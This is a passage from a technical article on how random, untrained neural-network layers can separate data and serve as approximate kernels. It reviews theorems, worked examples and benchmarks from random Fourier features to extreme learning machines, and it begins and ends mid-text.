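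Real data are not perfectly flat, so the theorems use a more flexible measure called the Gaussian width. To compute it for a set X, draw a Gaussian vector g, find the largest value of g·x in the set, and average over many draws:

w(X) = E[ max g·x ], with the maximum taken over x in X.

A ball of radius 1 in k dimensions has a width of about √k. N points inside that ball have a width of at most √(2 log N), regardless of k. A set that extends far in a few directions and hardly at all in the rest also has a small width. Width is the right quantity because a useful random hyperplane must not cut through a class, and the further the class spreads in a typical random direction, the less room it leaves for the hyperplane.

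In Dirksen and colleagues' result, the second layer's width is exponential in the square of this quantity, so classes that fill a d-dimensional ball need a width exponential in d. Classes made up of small balls avoid this if the balls' radius is below about 1/√d.

### One random layer

*Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable* (Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun, 2022) proves that a single random layer can make two classes linearly separable if it is wide enough. The proof orders the points by their distance from the origin, farthest first. Each point lies on the surface of a ball that contains all the later points, and the later points of the other class are at least δ away from that point. A hyperplane can therefore cut off a cap of the ball that contains the point but no later points of the other class. For every point, a wide enough random layer has a unit that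 makes such a cut.

The readout weights are chosen in the reverse order, starting with the innermost point. Each unit's weight takes the sign of its own point's class and is large enough that, at that point, the unit's contribution outweighs the combined contribution of all the units that already have weights. The units that get their weights later belong to points farther out. At the current point, such a unit outputs zero by construction if its own point is in the other class, and pushes the total in the right direction if its own point is in the same class. Every point is therefore classified correctly.

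For N points within a distance R of the origin, in d dimensions, with weight vectors of length 1 and λ = R, the layer succeeds with probability at least 1 − η if its width is at least

8(d − 1) · (8R²/δ²)^d · log(N/η).

For XOR and a 99% chance of success, the formula gives 767 units, while the direct calculation above needed 34. The gap between the classes has a much larger effect in higher dimensions. Halving δ multiplies the bound by 4^d, which is about a trillion for d = 20. Ghosal and colleagues also prove a version that replaces d with a multiple of the squared Gaussian width plus a term for the radius. Adding coordinates alone no longer raises the bound, but the quantity that replaces d is still in the exponent.

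Outvoting also leaves only a small margin around the hyperplane, because each new weight may have to be many times larger than the earlier ones combined. For the four XOR corners, the guaranteed margin is about 0.00002. The two hand-chosen units give a margin of 0.5 when their weight vectors are scaled to length 1. With the same radius and gap, each additional point would divide the guaranteed margin by about 17.

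These width requirements come from allowing any arrangement of the classes, and more orderly classes need far less width. Xu and colleagues studied two classes that each lie in their own r-dimensional subspace, with the subspaces meeting only at the origin, and used units that square their input instead of applying ReLU. XOR is one such case because each class lies on one diagonal. A single random unit solves it, because (w·x)² has one value at both "equal" corners and a different value at both "opposite" ones. For larger subspaces, they give each unit an output weight of +1 or −1, depending on which subspace is closer to its weight vector. For a fixed smallest angle between the subspaces, a width proportional to r³ log r is enough for the weighted sum of the units to classify every point correctly except the origin. In their simulations, ReLU layers needed similar widths.

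### Classes without bounds

The theorems for ReLU layers described so far assume bounded classes. *Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (Liu and Yang, 2026) removes this assumption. Each class is a finite collection of convex cells, which may be unbounded, and cells of different classes must be a positive distance apart. In addition, for any two cells from different classes, no two directions from a point in the first to a point in the second may be exactly opposite, including limiting directions. If v and −v both occurred, a unit could put the two cells on different sides of its hyperplane only if its weight vector were exactly perpendicular to v, which has probability zero for a random vector. Bounded convex cells with a gap between them always meet this condition.

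The two layers do much the same jobs as before, separating each cell of one class from the entire other class and then combining the results. The proof writes the desired score as a weighted average over all possible random units and shows that a limited number of draws approximates this average at every point at once, so no single hyperplane has to cut off a whole cell. With the gap and the other parameters fixed, the required width of each layer grows only with the square of a Gaussian width, which Liu and Yang compute from the directions between cells. The required layer width is therefore at most proportional to the intrinsic dimension, whereas the previous bounds for ReLU layers were exponential.

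Some of this width is unavoidable. A layer with fewer units than input dimensions gives some pairs of distinct points identical outputs. Liu and Yang constructed cone-shaped classes for which such a pair is likely to have one point in each class, in which case no later layer can tell the two points apart. Depth can matter too. For example, the points in three dimensions whose coordinates all have absolute value at least 1 can be split into two classes by the sign of the product of each point's coordinates. A ReLU network with one hidden layer of finite width cannot separate these classes, whether its weights are random or trained, but a network with two hidden layers can.

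Liu and Yang also tested small networks on four flat ellipsoids in an XOR arrangement, in a space of 1,024 dimensions. They checked separation for every point of the ellipsoids, not just for a sample. These were the smallest pairs of widths, by total number of units, that succeeded in at least 190 of 200 random draws:

| Squared Gaussian width | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 | 12 |
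| 0.5 | 16 | 24 |
| 1 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 112 |
| 3 | 56 | 256 |

Layers of 16 and 24 units were still enough to separate the classes when the intrinsic dimension rose from 32 to 512 and the squared width stayed near 0.5. This supports the claim that geometry matters more than the number of dimensions. It also shows that random networks can succeed at sizes far below what the general theorems require, at least when the classes are simple and well separated.

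### Strips that random networks cannot separate

The condition on directions matters. Liu and Yang's counterexample uses three horizontal strips in the plane that start at x = 0 and extend infinitely to the right. One class is the middle strip, with y between −½ and ½. The other class consists of two strips, one with y between 1 and 2 and the other with y between −2 and −1. The gap between the classes is ½ everywhere. Two chosen units separate them, since ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y) = |y| is at most ½ on the middle strip and at least 1 on the others.

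A random unit computes ReLU(w₁x + w₂y + b), and w₁ is almost surely not exactly zero. Far enough to the right, w₁x outweighs the other two terms, and the unit is either on across all three strips or off across all three. Out there, the layer has no bends left. It is a linear map plus a constant, so it sends the midpoint of two points to the midpoint of their outputs:

F(x, 0) = ½F(x, 1) + ½F(x, −1).

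Any linear readout that is positive at (x, 1) and (x, −1) is also positive at (x, 0), which belongs to the other class. With another random layer, the same problem occurs further out. So a random ReLU network of any fixed depth and width almost surely fails to separate the strips.

Pixel values are bounded, so no set of photographs contains an infinite strip. If the strips stop at a finite length L, the theorem of Ghosal and colleagues applies again, but its width bound grows as the fourth power of L/δ, up to a logarithmic factor, even in this two-dimensional example. Long thin classes that lie side by side are hard for random weights to separate because few units bend in the narrow gap between them. Photographs of two similar dog breeds may well be like this, if lighting and pose change the pixels far more than the breed does.

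### From a hyperplane that exists to one that data can find

These theorems support the premise that features can separate classes without training, but their assumptions do not exactly match an untrained sender in a stitching experiment. The theorems apply to one or two fully connected layers that can be as wide as necessary, with biases spread over a suitable range. A convolutional network reuses the same weights across the image, has a fixed number of channels, and often starts with all its biases at zero. The zero biases probably matter little for photographs, since making an image brighter or darker rarely changes what it shows.

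A bigger difference is that the proofs construct the readout with full knowledge of both classes, while a probe or a stitch has only training examples. Dirksen and colleagues point out that a positive margin makes learning from examples possible, and cite a standard error bound for the hyperplane with the largest margin. If all feature vectors have length at most 1, the main term of this bound is 2/(μ√m), where μ is the margin and m is the number of examples. For a margin of 0.001, the bound guarantees nothing until there are more than four million examples. The ReLU theorems often guarantee only far smaller margins. Actual margins may be much larger, but one has to measure them.

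Knowing the data also reduces the number of units needed. *Memorization With Neural Nets* (Dirksen, Finke and Genzel, 2023) gives a randomized algorithm for building a network with two hidden layers that correctly classifies every point in two finite classes. The network's size depends on the number of balls needed to cover the classes and on the gap between them, not on the number of examples. This size avoids the exponential factors of the purely random constructions.

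Random layers of ordinary size can separate a training set of photographs. Xu and colleagues fed the raw pixels of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images into a single random layer and trained a linear classifier on the outputs. It reached near-perfect training accuracy with 2,048 to 4,096 units, and the result was similar for Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. However, at 4,096 units there are only about 2.4 images per unit, not far above Cover's capacity of two, and capacity is higher when each class contains only a tenth of the images. The classifier might therefore have fitted shuffled labels almost as well.

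## Random features as approximate kernels and what their readouts can learn

To predict the labels of new photographs, a readout has to give similar outputs to inputs of the same class, so it matters which inputs the random layer represents as similar. A kernel measures this similarity. As the random layer gets wider, its kernel approaches a fixed function that doesn't depend on the weights drawn. From this function we can work out which labellings a readout can learn from a few examples, which take many, and which it cannot learn.

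### Kernels and feature vectors

A kernel is a function k(x, y) that gives the inner product φ(x)·φ(y) of two inputs' feature vectors. We can often compute it without computing the feature vectors. For example, if the inputs have two coordinates and the features are x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂², the inner product is x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂², which equals (x·y)². For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 pixel values, the list of squares and products has about 4.7 million entries, but computing (x·y)² still takes only one inner product and one squaring.

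The kernel is also all we need to train a linear readout. Ridge regression chooses the readout weights w by least squares with an added penalty λ‖w‖². The best w is always a combination of the training examples' feature vectors, Σ cᵢφ(xᵢ), because any part of w perpendicular to all of them would raise the penalty without changing the training outputs. The output for a new input is therefore

f(x) = w·φ(x) = Σ cᵢ·k(xᵢ, x).

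Each training example contributes to the prediction in proportion to its similarity to the new input. The feature vectors can be infinitely long. The drawback is that the table of similarities between N training examples has N² entries, which takes a lot of memory and computation when N is large.

### Random Fourier features

In *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines* (2007), Rahimi and Recht avoided this problem by drawing a moderate number of random features whose inner products approximate a chosen kernel. Their best-known method works for kernels that depend only on the difference x − y, such as the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2). This kernel is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3.

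Bochner's theorem guarantees that any continuous kernel of this kind is, up to scale, an average of waves cos(ω·(x − y)) over some probability distribution of the frequency vector ω. For the Gaussian kernel, the entries of ω are independent standard normal numbers. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw D frequency vectors ω₁, …, ω_D from the kernel's distribution.
2. For each input x, compute cos(ωⱼ·x) and sin(ωⱼ·x) for every j, and divide all 2D values by √D to get the feature vector z(x).
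3. Train a linear readout on z(x).

Since cos a·cos b + sin a·sin b = cos(a − b), the inner product z(x)·z(y) is the average of D values cos(ωⱼ·(x − y)), and its expected value is k(x, y). Each value lies between −1 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr( |z(x)·z(y) − k(x, y)| ≥ ε ) ≤ 2·exp(−Dε²/2).

For a given pair of inputs, 1,060 frequencies are enough to get within 0.1 of the kernel with 99% probability, however many coordinates the inputs have. Rahimi and Recht also bounded the probability that the error reaches ε for any pair in a region of diameter B:

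2⁸·(σB/ε)²·exp( −Dε² / (4(d + 2)) ),

where σ² is the average squared length of ω and d is the number of input coordinates. The proof applies the inequality for single pairs to a fine grid and uses the smoothness of the features to cover the gaps. For the Gaussian kernel in 20 dimensions and a region of diameter 10, the formula requires about 200,000 frequencies for the same accuracy and confidence.

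A readout often needs far fewer random features. On a classification task with 32,000 training examples, Rahimi and Recht got a test error of 14.9% with 500 frequencies, compared with 15.1% for an exact support vector machine, a standard kernel classifier. On a forest-cover data set, however, 5,000 frequencies gave 11.6%, compared with 2.2% for the exact method. They attribute the gap to the task, which depends more on memorising local detail than on smooth interpolation. The type of random feature also matters, since features that record which cell of a randomly placed grid an input falls into matched the exact method's 2.2%.

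### The kernel of a random ReLU layer

The same averaging applies to a random ReLU layer. Take m units without biases whose weights are independent standard normal numbers. For two inputs x and y, the products ReLU(w·x)·ReLU(w·y) are independent draws from one distribution, so their average converges as m grows. Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009), calculated the limit:

(2/m)·Σ ReLU(wᵢ·x)·ReLU(wᵢ·y) → k(x, y) = (1/π)·‖x‖·‖y‖·( sin θ + (π − θ)·cos θ ),

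where θ is the angle between x and y. They call it an arc-cosine kernel, because θ is the arc cosine of the normalised inner product.

We can check the formula by hand at 90°, using x = (1, 0) and y = (0, 1). A unit's responses are then ReLU(w₁) and ReLU(w₂), which are independent and each average 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Twice the product of these averages is 1/π, or about 0.318, which matches the formula. The value for a finite layer of m units fluctuates around this with a standard deviation of about 0.95/√m, so it is typically between 0.22 and 0.41 for 100 units and between 0.31 and 0.33 for 10,000.

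For inputs of length 1, the formula gives:

| Angle between inputs | Their inner product | Kernel | Angle between representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 | 0° |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.609 | 52° |
| 90° | 0 | 0.318 | 71° |
| 120° | −0.5 | 0.109 | 84° |
| 180° | −1 | 0 | 90° |

The layer keeps the order of the angles but compresses them. Cho and Saul apply the formula repeatedly to get the kernels of deeper random networks. Two opposite inputs are 90° apart after one layer, 71° after two and 60° after three, so each additional random layer makes all inputs look more alike. This may partly explain why untrained senders stitched especially badly at late layers in Bansal and colleagues' experiments, although their networks also had components that this calculation leaves out.

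Cho and Saul tested support vector machines with such kernels, which amount to linear readouts of infinitely wide random networks. One task was to decide whether a rectangle in a small image was wider than it was tall, and another was to decide whether a white region was convex. For networks of one to six layers and several types of unit, the test error was 22.4% to 25.6% on rectangles and 17.2% to 20.5% on convexity. The best earlier results from deep belief networks, which are trained, were 22.5% and 18.6%. Classifiers using untrained features were therefore about as accurate on new images as those using trained features.

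### Two random layers with the same geometry

The limiting kernel depends only on the two inputs because the weights average out. If we draw two random layers of the same width independently, their units do not correspond. But as the width grows, the scaled inner product between any two inputs' features approaches the same value in both layers.

Let the rows of H and G be the two layers' representations of the same set of inputs. If all the inner products agree exactly, then HHᵀ = GGᵀ, so G = HQ for some rotation or reflection Q. Two sufficiently wide random layers therefore have nearly the same geometry, even though neither has been trained.

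This complicates the rival explanation of stitching, because two wide random layers share a code in the geometric sense, so we can't describe a successful stitch between them as the transfer of labels between unrelated codes. The shared code comes from passing the same inputs through weights with the same distribution, so it is not evidence of learning, even though the pair would score nearly perfectly on any similarity measure that ignores rotations. Random layers with different activation functions or weight distributions generally have different kernels, and training changes a network's kernel in ways that this argument does not cover.

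### Labels that a readout learns quickly

Let the rows of Z be the random feature vectors of the training inputs, and let y be the vector of their labels. Ridge regression gives w = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, so the output for a new input is

f(x) = z(x)·Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹y.

The features appear only in inner products, which converge to the kernel as the random layer widens. For a fixed training set, the readout therefore approaches ridge regression with that kernel.

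How much such a readout learns depends on the kernel's eigenfunctions. A function ψ is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue η if averaging k(x, x′)·ψ(x′) over all inputs x′ gives η·ψ(x). The target, meaning the function that assigns the correct labels, can be split into components along the eigenfunctions. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, used methods from statistical physics to calculate how quickly the readout learns each component. With P training examples, it recovers on average a fraction

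Pη / (Pη + κ)

of the component with eigenvalue η. Here κ is an effective penalty, which is at least λ and can be computed from λ, P and the eigenvalues. At a given κ, a component with a tenth of the eigenvalue needs ten times as many examples.

Consider inputs spread evenly around a circle and a wide random ReLU layer without biases. The eigenfunctions are waves around the circle, and the formula gives these results for 50 examples and κ = 0.5:

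| Cycles around the circle | Eigenvalue | Fraction recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (constant) | 0.405 | 98% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 96% |
| 2 | 0.045 | 82% |
| 3 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.0018 | 15% |

Adding more examples or units would not recover the three-cycle wave. Since ReLU(u) = u/2 + |u|/2, each unit's response is a one-cycle wave plus a function that has equal values at opposite points of the circle. A three-cycle wave has opposite values there, so the layer cannot produce it. Adding random biases removes this restriction.

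Suppose we label 1,000 points on the circle in two ways. The smooth labelling gives +1 to the right half and −1 to the left half. About 81% of its power (the sum of its squared components) is in a one-cycle wave. That wave has the correct sign everywhere except on the boundary, so a readout that learns only this wave will classify new points correctly.

In the random labelling, a coin toss sets each point's label. The labelling's power spreads evenly over all 1,000 independent directions, so the constant and the two one-cycle waves together contain only 0.3% of it on average. A layer with biases and enough units can still fit these labels using the components with tiny eigenvalues, but that doesn't help it predict new coin tosses. The inputs and features are the same in both cases, but only the smooth labels are linearly decodable.

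Canatar and colleagues measure how well a task suits a kernel by its cumulative power, the share of the target's power in the kernel's leading eigenfunctions. In their experiments on handwritten digits, telling 0 from 1 required fewer examples than telling 8 from 9. The two tasks had very similar eigenvalues, but the 0-versus-1 target had more of its power in the leading eigenfunctions. With a Gaussian kernel, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 also had similar eigenvalues but very different cumulative power. The predicted learning curves closely matched the measured ones. Whether labels can be decoded from a random layer therefore depends partly on the labels.

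### How many examples and features a readout needs

The kernel limit assumes unlimited width. Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, proved a bound for K random features and m training examples. The features φ(x; w) have absolute value at most 1, the algorithm draws their parameters w from a density p, and it keeps every readout weight between −C/K and C/K. They compare the trained readout with the best function of the form

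f(x) = ∫ α(w)·φ(x; w) dw, with |α(w)| ≤ C·p(w).

The condition on α excludes functions that rely heavily on features the algorithm rarely draws. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the readout's expected loss on new inputs exceeds that of the best such function by at most a constant times

(1/√m + 1/√K)·L·C·√log(1/δ),

where L is the greatest steepness of the loss function.

The term 1/√K comes from an averaging argument. If we draw w₁, …, w_K and give each feature the coefficient α(wₖ)/p(wₖ), the average of the K terms has expected value f(x). No term exceeds C in absolute value, so the average typically differs from f(x) by at most about C/√K. The term 1/√m is the usual sampling error from estimating the readout on m examples. With 50,000 examples and 512 features, 1/√K is about ten times as large as 1/√m, so adding features improves the guarantee more than adding examples.

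The bound only compares the readout with the best function in the class, which may itself be poor. *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks* recommends experiments on real data as the most reliable way to tell whether the class contains good predictors. Later theory gives stronger guarantees in some settings. Liu and Yang cite a result that, under suitable assumptions, ridge regression on random features can learn at the same rate as ridge regression with the full kernel. Sun and Gilbert (2018), in *On the Approximation Capabilities of ReLU Neural Networks and Random ReLU Features*, proved that random ReLU features are universally consistent, meaning that the error approaches the lowest possible value with enough features and examples.

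Without a limit on the readout weights, adding features or examples can temporarily make predictions worse. This happens near the interpolation threshold, where there are just enough features to fit every training label exactly. Mei and Montanari analysed this in *The generalization error of random features regression* (2019) and obtained a "double descent" curve. As the number of features grows, test error falls, rises to a peak near the threshold, and then falls again.

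Canatar and colleagues give a simple formula for N equally important features and no ridge penalty. Let a be the number of examples per feature and s² the variance of the noise in the labels. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, the expected error is

1 − a + s²·a/(1 − a) for a < 1, and s²/(a − 1) for a > 1.

With s² = 0.1, the error is 0.6 at 0.5 examples per feature, about 10 at 0.99 or 1.01, and 0.1 at 2. Near one example per feature, essentially only one readout fits all the labels, including their noise, and it usually needs very large weights. A ridge penalty reduces this peak in error, but a probe trained without one on about as many examples as features could greatly underestimate what is decodable. A 512-dimensional probe trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 has far more examples than features.

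### Polynomial degree and the number of features

Enough random features can fit any reasonable function, but the number needed can be enormous. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) showed how this number grows with the polynomial degree of the target. They assumed inputs spread uniformly over a sphere in d dimensions and unlimited examples. If the number of random units is well above d^ℓ but well below d^(ℓ+1), the best readout captures the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most ℓ, and essentially nothing else. Between d and d² units, for example, the random layer does no better than linear regression on the raw inputs.

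The test target was the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half. In simulations with up to 100 dimensions, the readout did no better than a constant prediction. A network with roughly d suitably chosen units can approximate the same function well.

The proof is essentially a count of directions. Suppose the target contains only terms of degree above ℓ. There are B independent polynomials of degree ℓ + 1, where B grows like d^(ℓ+1), and at least as many of each higher degree. The high-degree part of a random unit points in a random direction in the space of these polynomials, so on average it accounts for at most about 1/B of the target. If the number of units N is much smaller than B, the high-degree parts of different units are nearly perpendicular, so their contributions add up to at most about N/B. For quadratic terms in 3,072 dimensions,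 B is about 4.7 million, so 512 units capture at most about 0.01% of the target.

The limit remains at infinite width when examples are scarce. A kernel readout has the form Σ cᵢ·k(xᵢ, x), so the n training inputs act as random weight vectors and the same counting argument applies. With far fewer than d^(ℓ+1) examples, no kernel that depends only on the inputs' inner product can fit anything beyond degree ℓ.

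Photographs are not uniformly distributed on a sphere. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that for data close to a lower-dimensional subspace, the dimension of the subspace might replace d. Common image sets have an estimated intrinsic dimension of at most about 40. If that is right, a few thousand random units might be enough to capture quadratic terms, since 40² is 1,600. This is only a rough extrapolation, because images don't lie in a flat subspace.

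The theorem also shows how closely two random layers of realistic width agree. Direct matching has to reproduce each unit of the receiver, a single ReLU neuron with fresh weights. If the sender has between d and d² units, the best linear map recovers only the linear part of that neuron, about 73% of its variance. Between d² and d³ units, it recovers about 97%. The two layers' kernels can be almost the same even when a linear map misses about a quarter of each unit's variance. For typical pairs of inputs, the quadratic part changes the inner product by about 1/d, which is less than the random fluctuation of 1/√m until the width m reaches d².

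### A neuron that random features cannot approximate

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved a stronger negative result for inputs with independent standard normal coordinates. The target is one neuron, ReLU(w*·x + b*), where w* has length d³. The features can be the outputs of random networks of any depth. For a certain b* and every direction of w*, a readout of r features with coefficients u₁, …, u_r can reach a mean squared error of 1/50 only if

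r·max|uᵢ| ≥ exp(cd) / (200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0, except with a probability that is exponentially small in d. Either the number of features or the size of the coefficients has to grow exponentially with the dimension.

The proof goes through a rapidly oscillating function:

1. Adding about 6d² ReLU neurons with the same weight vector and different biases produces a wave that rises and falls along one direction.
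2. If the direction is random, the wave is almost uncorrelated with any function fixed in advance. The average squared correlation is exponentially small in d.
3. A combination of random features with moderate coefficients is therefore also almost uncorrelated with the wave and cannot approximate it.
4. If the features could approximate each neuron in the sum well enough, they could approximate the wave. At least one of the neurons must therefore be out of reach.
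5. The inputs and the random weights have no preferred direction, so the result holds for every direction of w*.

A second theorem covers any features drawn from a fixed distribution, including kernel features, but guarantees only that some direction is hard. By contrast, gradient descent can efficiently learn single ReLU neurons from Gaussian inputs, though Yehudai and Shamir note that existing proofs usually leave out the bias.

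The required squared error of 1/50 is tiny compared with the neuron's weighted input, which has a standard deviation of d³, or 1,000 in ten dimensions. A readout that only has to put an image in one of ten classes can work with much larger errors. Yehudai and Shamir also proved that random features can fit polynomials of low degree, with a number of features that is exponential in the degree but not in the dimension. Their result about the neuron is therefore more of an obstacle to the rival explanation of stitching at early layers, where the receiver's tail may need precise features, than at late layers, where the class may be enough.

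### When trained features do better

Random features also struggle with some compositions of functions. Sun and Gilbert proved that random ReLU features can approximate two functions easily but have much more difficulty with their composition, which a deeper trained network can approximate efficiently. In their experiments on such a composition, three-layer networks outperformed both random features and trained two-layer networks.

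*A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves that trained features beat fixed ones without assuming a particular input distribution, such as a Gaussian, as most such proofs do. The targets are rules of the form "at least one of m conditions holds", where each condition requires certain values for some of the m² yes-or-no variables in its own block. A two-layer ReLU network learns any such rule to a chosen accuracy under every input distribution, in a number of operations that grows like exp(m^(2/3)), up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. A linear readout of fixed features needs at least 2^(cm) features, for some constant c > 0, to represent all the rules.

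The hidden layer is trained with one noisy gradient step, and then the readout is trained as usual. After that step, some hidden units count how many variables from a relevant list have particular values, and the readout can use these counts to check the conditions. However, the network's connections already follow the blocks, and the lower bound applies to features that represent every rule without error. If a few errors were allowed, a fixed representation might need fewer features.

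Training only a small share of the units may provide much of the benefit of training them all. *Phase Transition from Random Features to Fully Trainable Networks* (He, Lao and colleagues, 2026) studies networks in which some hidden units are trainable and the rest stay random. Its theory represents the trainable units as draws from a distribution that suits the target. In one case with five-dimensional inputs and badly scaled random weights, making 4.1% of the units trainable achieved 90% of the possible reduction in the error bound. According to the paper's formula, the bound was still about 160 times its fully trained value, down from about 1,600 times with all units random. In experiments with networks of up to 15 layers, training error also fell quickly at first and then more slowly as the trainable share grew.

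## Extreme learning machines: training only the output layer

The simplest network with a trained readout on random features has one hidden layer, and training changes only its output weights. Engineers often call it an extreme learning machine (ELM). Comparisons with fully trained networks on many data sets show how much of a trained network's accuracy a linear readout can get from untrained features.

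### Three steps and no iteration

Huang, Zhu and Siew (2006), in *Extreme learning machine*, describe the algorithm for N training inputs xᵢ and L hidden units:

1. Draw a weight vector wⱼ and a bias bⱼ at random for every hidden unit.
2. Compute the output of every unit for every training input, g(wⱼ·xᵢ + bⱼ), where g is the activation function, and put the results in a matrix H with one row per input.
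3. Put the targets in the rows of a matrix T and set the output weights to β = H⁺T.

The pseudoinverse H⁺ gives the least-squares weights, or those with the smallest norm if several sets fit equally well. Direct matching in stitching uses the same formula with the receiver's activations G as targets instead of labels, which gives H⁺G. Ridge regression replaces step 3 with β = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹HᵀT.

XOR makes a convenient test, with corner coordinates of 0 and 1 and targets of 0 and 1. Suppose we draw three ReLU units and get these weights:

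- Unit 1: ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂ − 0.4)
- Unit 2: ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.9x₂ + 0.1)
- Unit 3: ReLU(0.7x₁ − 0.6x₂ + 0.2)

| Corner | Target | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Least squares | Ridge, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.20 |

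The three unit columns form the matrix H. Least squares gives the output weights −0.99, 1.34 and 1.22, and a threshold of 0.5 then classifies all four corners correctly. The ridge penalty shrinks the weights to −0.60, 1.01 and 0.98 without changing any of the predicted classes. If we add a fourth unit, ReLU(−0.8x₁ − 0.3x₂ + 0.5), H becomes a square, invertible matrix. The weights −1.26, 1.68, 1.39 and −0.89 then reproduce the targets exactly, apart from rounding.

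### The interpolation theorem

Huang and colleagues state a theorem that if the activation function is infinitely differentiable and the weights and biases come from a continuous distribution, N random units fit any N distinct examples exactly with probability one. They argue that H is then invertible, so Hβ = T has a solution for every T.

The theorem is too broad as stated. The function g(z) = z is infinitely differentiable, but units that use it compute only linear functions of the input, so no number of them can fit XOR. The conclusion is correct for the sigmoid, the S-shaped function that Huang and colleagues used in their experiments. With the sigmoid, the determinant of H is an analytic function of the random weights, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of probability zero. It is not zero everywhere, because the sigmoid is not a polynomial and so some choice of weights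 makes the determinant nonzero.

*Integer-Only Operations on Extreme Learning Machine Test Time Classification* (2026) lists ReLU among the functions the theorem covers, but N ReLU units are sometimes too few. For example, ReLU(−0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.3) is zero at all four corners of the square, and a random draw can easily produce a unit like this. Drawing some extra units solves the problem.

Even where the theorem holds, it guarantees only a fit to the training examples, because T can contain any targets. The four units in the XOR example can fit any of the 16 labellings of the corners equally well. The theorem corresponds to the case of Cover's theorem with no more points than dimensions, and adds that random units supply linearly independent feature vectors. With one example per feature, as here, readouts without a ridge penalty tend to predict worst.

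A second theorem allows fewer than N units if a small error is acceptable, but its proof uses only the fact that N units are always enough, so it tells us nothing about smaller networks. Huang and colleagues argue that an ELM should predict well because the pseudoinverse gives the smallest output weights that fit the data, and a theory by Bartlett links small weights to good generalisation. But these weights can still be very large, so only tests on new data can show whether the network generalises.

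### Benchmarks in 2006 and since

Huang and colleagues ran their tests on a Pentium 4 computer. They compared ELMs with support vector machines and with backpropagation, which trains all the weights of a network, in a fast variant called Levenberg–Marquardt. They chose the number of hidden units by cross-validation and averaged most results over 50 trials. On 13 regression data sets, the ELM had a lower test error than backpropagation every time, and a lower one than the support vector machine on five. The classification results included:

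| Task | ELM accuracy | Backpropagation accuracy | ELM training time | Backpropagation training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes diagnosis | 77.6% | 74.7% | 0.01 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Satellite images | 89.0% | 82.3% | 15 seconds | 3.5 hours |
| Image segments | 95.0% | 86.3% | 1.4 seconds | 1.3 hours |
| Shuttle control | 99.4% | 99.3% | 5.7 seconds | 1.7 hours |

The difference in speed is convincing, but the difference in accuracy is probably due largely to weak baselines. On the satellite images, backpropagation scored 95% on the training data and 82% on the test data, so it was overfitting badly. When classifying types of forest cover, the ELM scored 90.2% and the support vector machine 89.9%. Rahimi and Recht's exact kernel classifier later did much better on forest-cover data, although it may have had more training examples.

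Zozoulenko, Cass and Gonon (2025), in *Random Feature Representation Boosting*, made a more careful comparison on 91 tabular data sets. They tuned every method separately on each data set, and they always tested on data that the tuning had not used. These are the averages:

| Model | Classification accuracy | Regression error | Time per classification fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 82.1% | 0.540 | 0.2 seconds |
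| One random hidden layer | 84.5% | 0.434 | 1.2 seconds |
| Trained residual network | 85.1% | 0.412 | 20.9 seconds |
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 85.3% | 0.394 | 3.9 seconds |

By both measures, the random layer achieved about 80% of the trained network's improvement over a linear model. This may slightly overstate how well random features perform, because the random weights came from SWIM, which builds each unit's weights from a pair of training inputs. Each data set was also limited to 5,000 examples, and training the features tends to help more when there are more data. Zozoulenko and colleagues' own method, which stacks random layers and fits linear maps between them, beat the trained network on average in the main comparison. On three of four larger data sets, the trained network eventually overtook it, and the single random layer did worse than the stacked ones at every size.

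Stronger trained networks exist too. On *TabArena* (2025), a ranking of methods for tabular data, two extensively tuned networks and a form of boosted trees took the top places.

*Solving Inverse Parametrized Problems via Finite Elements and Extreme Learning Networks* (2026) isolates the effect of training by comparing ELMs with trained networks of the same architecture. The trained networks had smaller errors but took much more computation to fit. The ELMs' error fell roughly as 1/√M with M hidden units, the rate expected from Rahimi and Recht's averaging argument for random features.

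ELMs remain popular in engineering, where speed often matters more than a small gain in accuracy. *Modelling non-linear aeroelastic loads in long-span bridges with extreme learning machines* (2026) uses them to model wind loads. In *XL MIMO Extreme Learning Machines* (2026), a random radio channel replaces the hidden layer and produces the random features physically.

### Earlier versions and the dispute over the name

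The idea is much older than the name. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, trace networks with a fixed random first layer back to work by Gamba and colleagues in 1961. Schmidt, Kraaijveld and Duin trained only the output weights of such a network in 1992, and Pao and colleagues did the same in 1994 with their random vector functional-link (RVFL) network. In the notation of Huang (2015), in *What are Extreme Learning Machines?*, slightly simplified, the outputs of the three designs are:

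| Network | Output |
|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | Σ βⱼ·g(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c |
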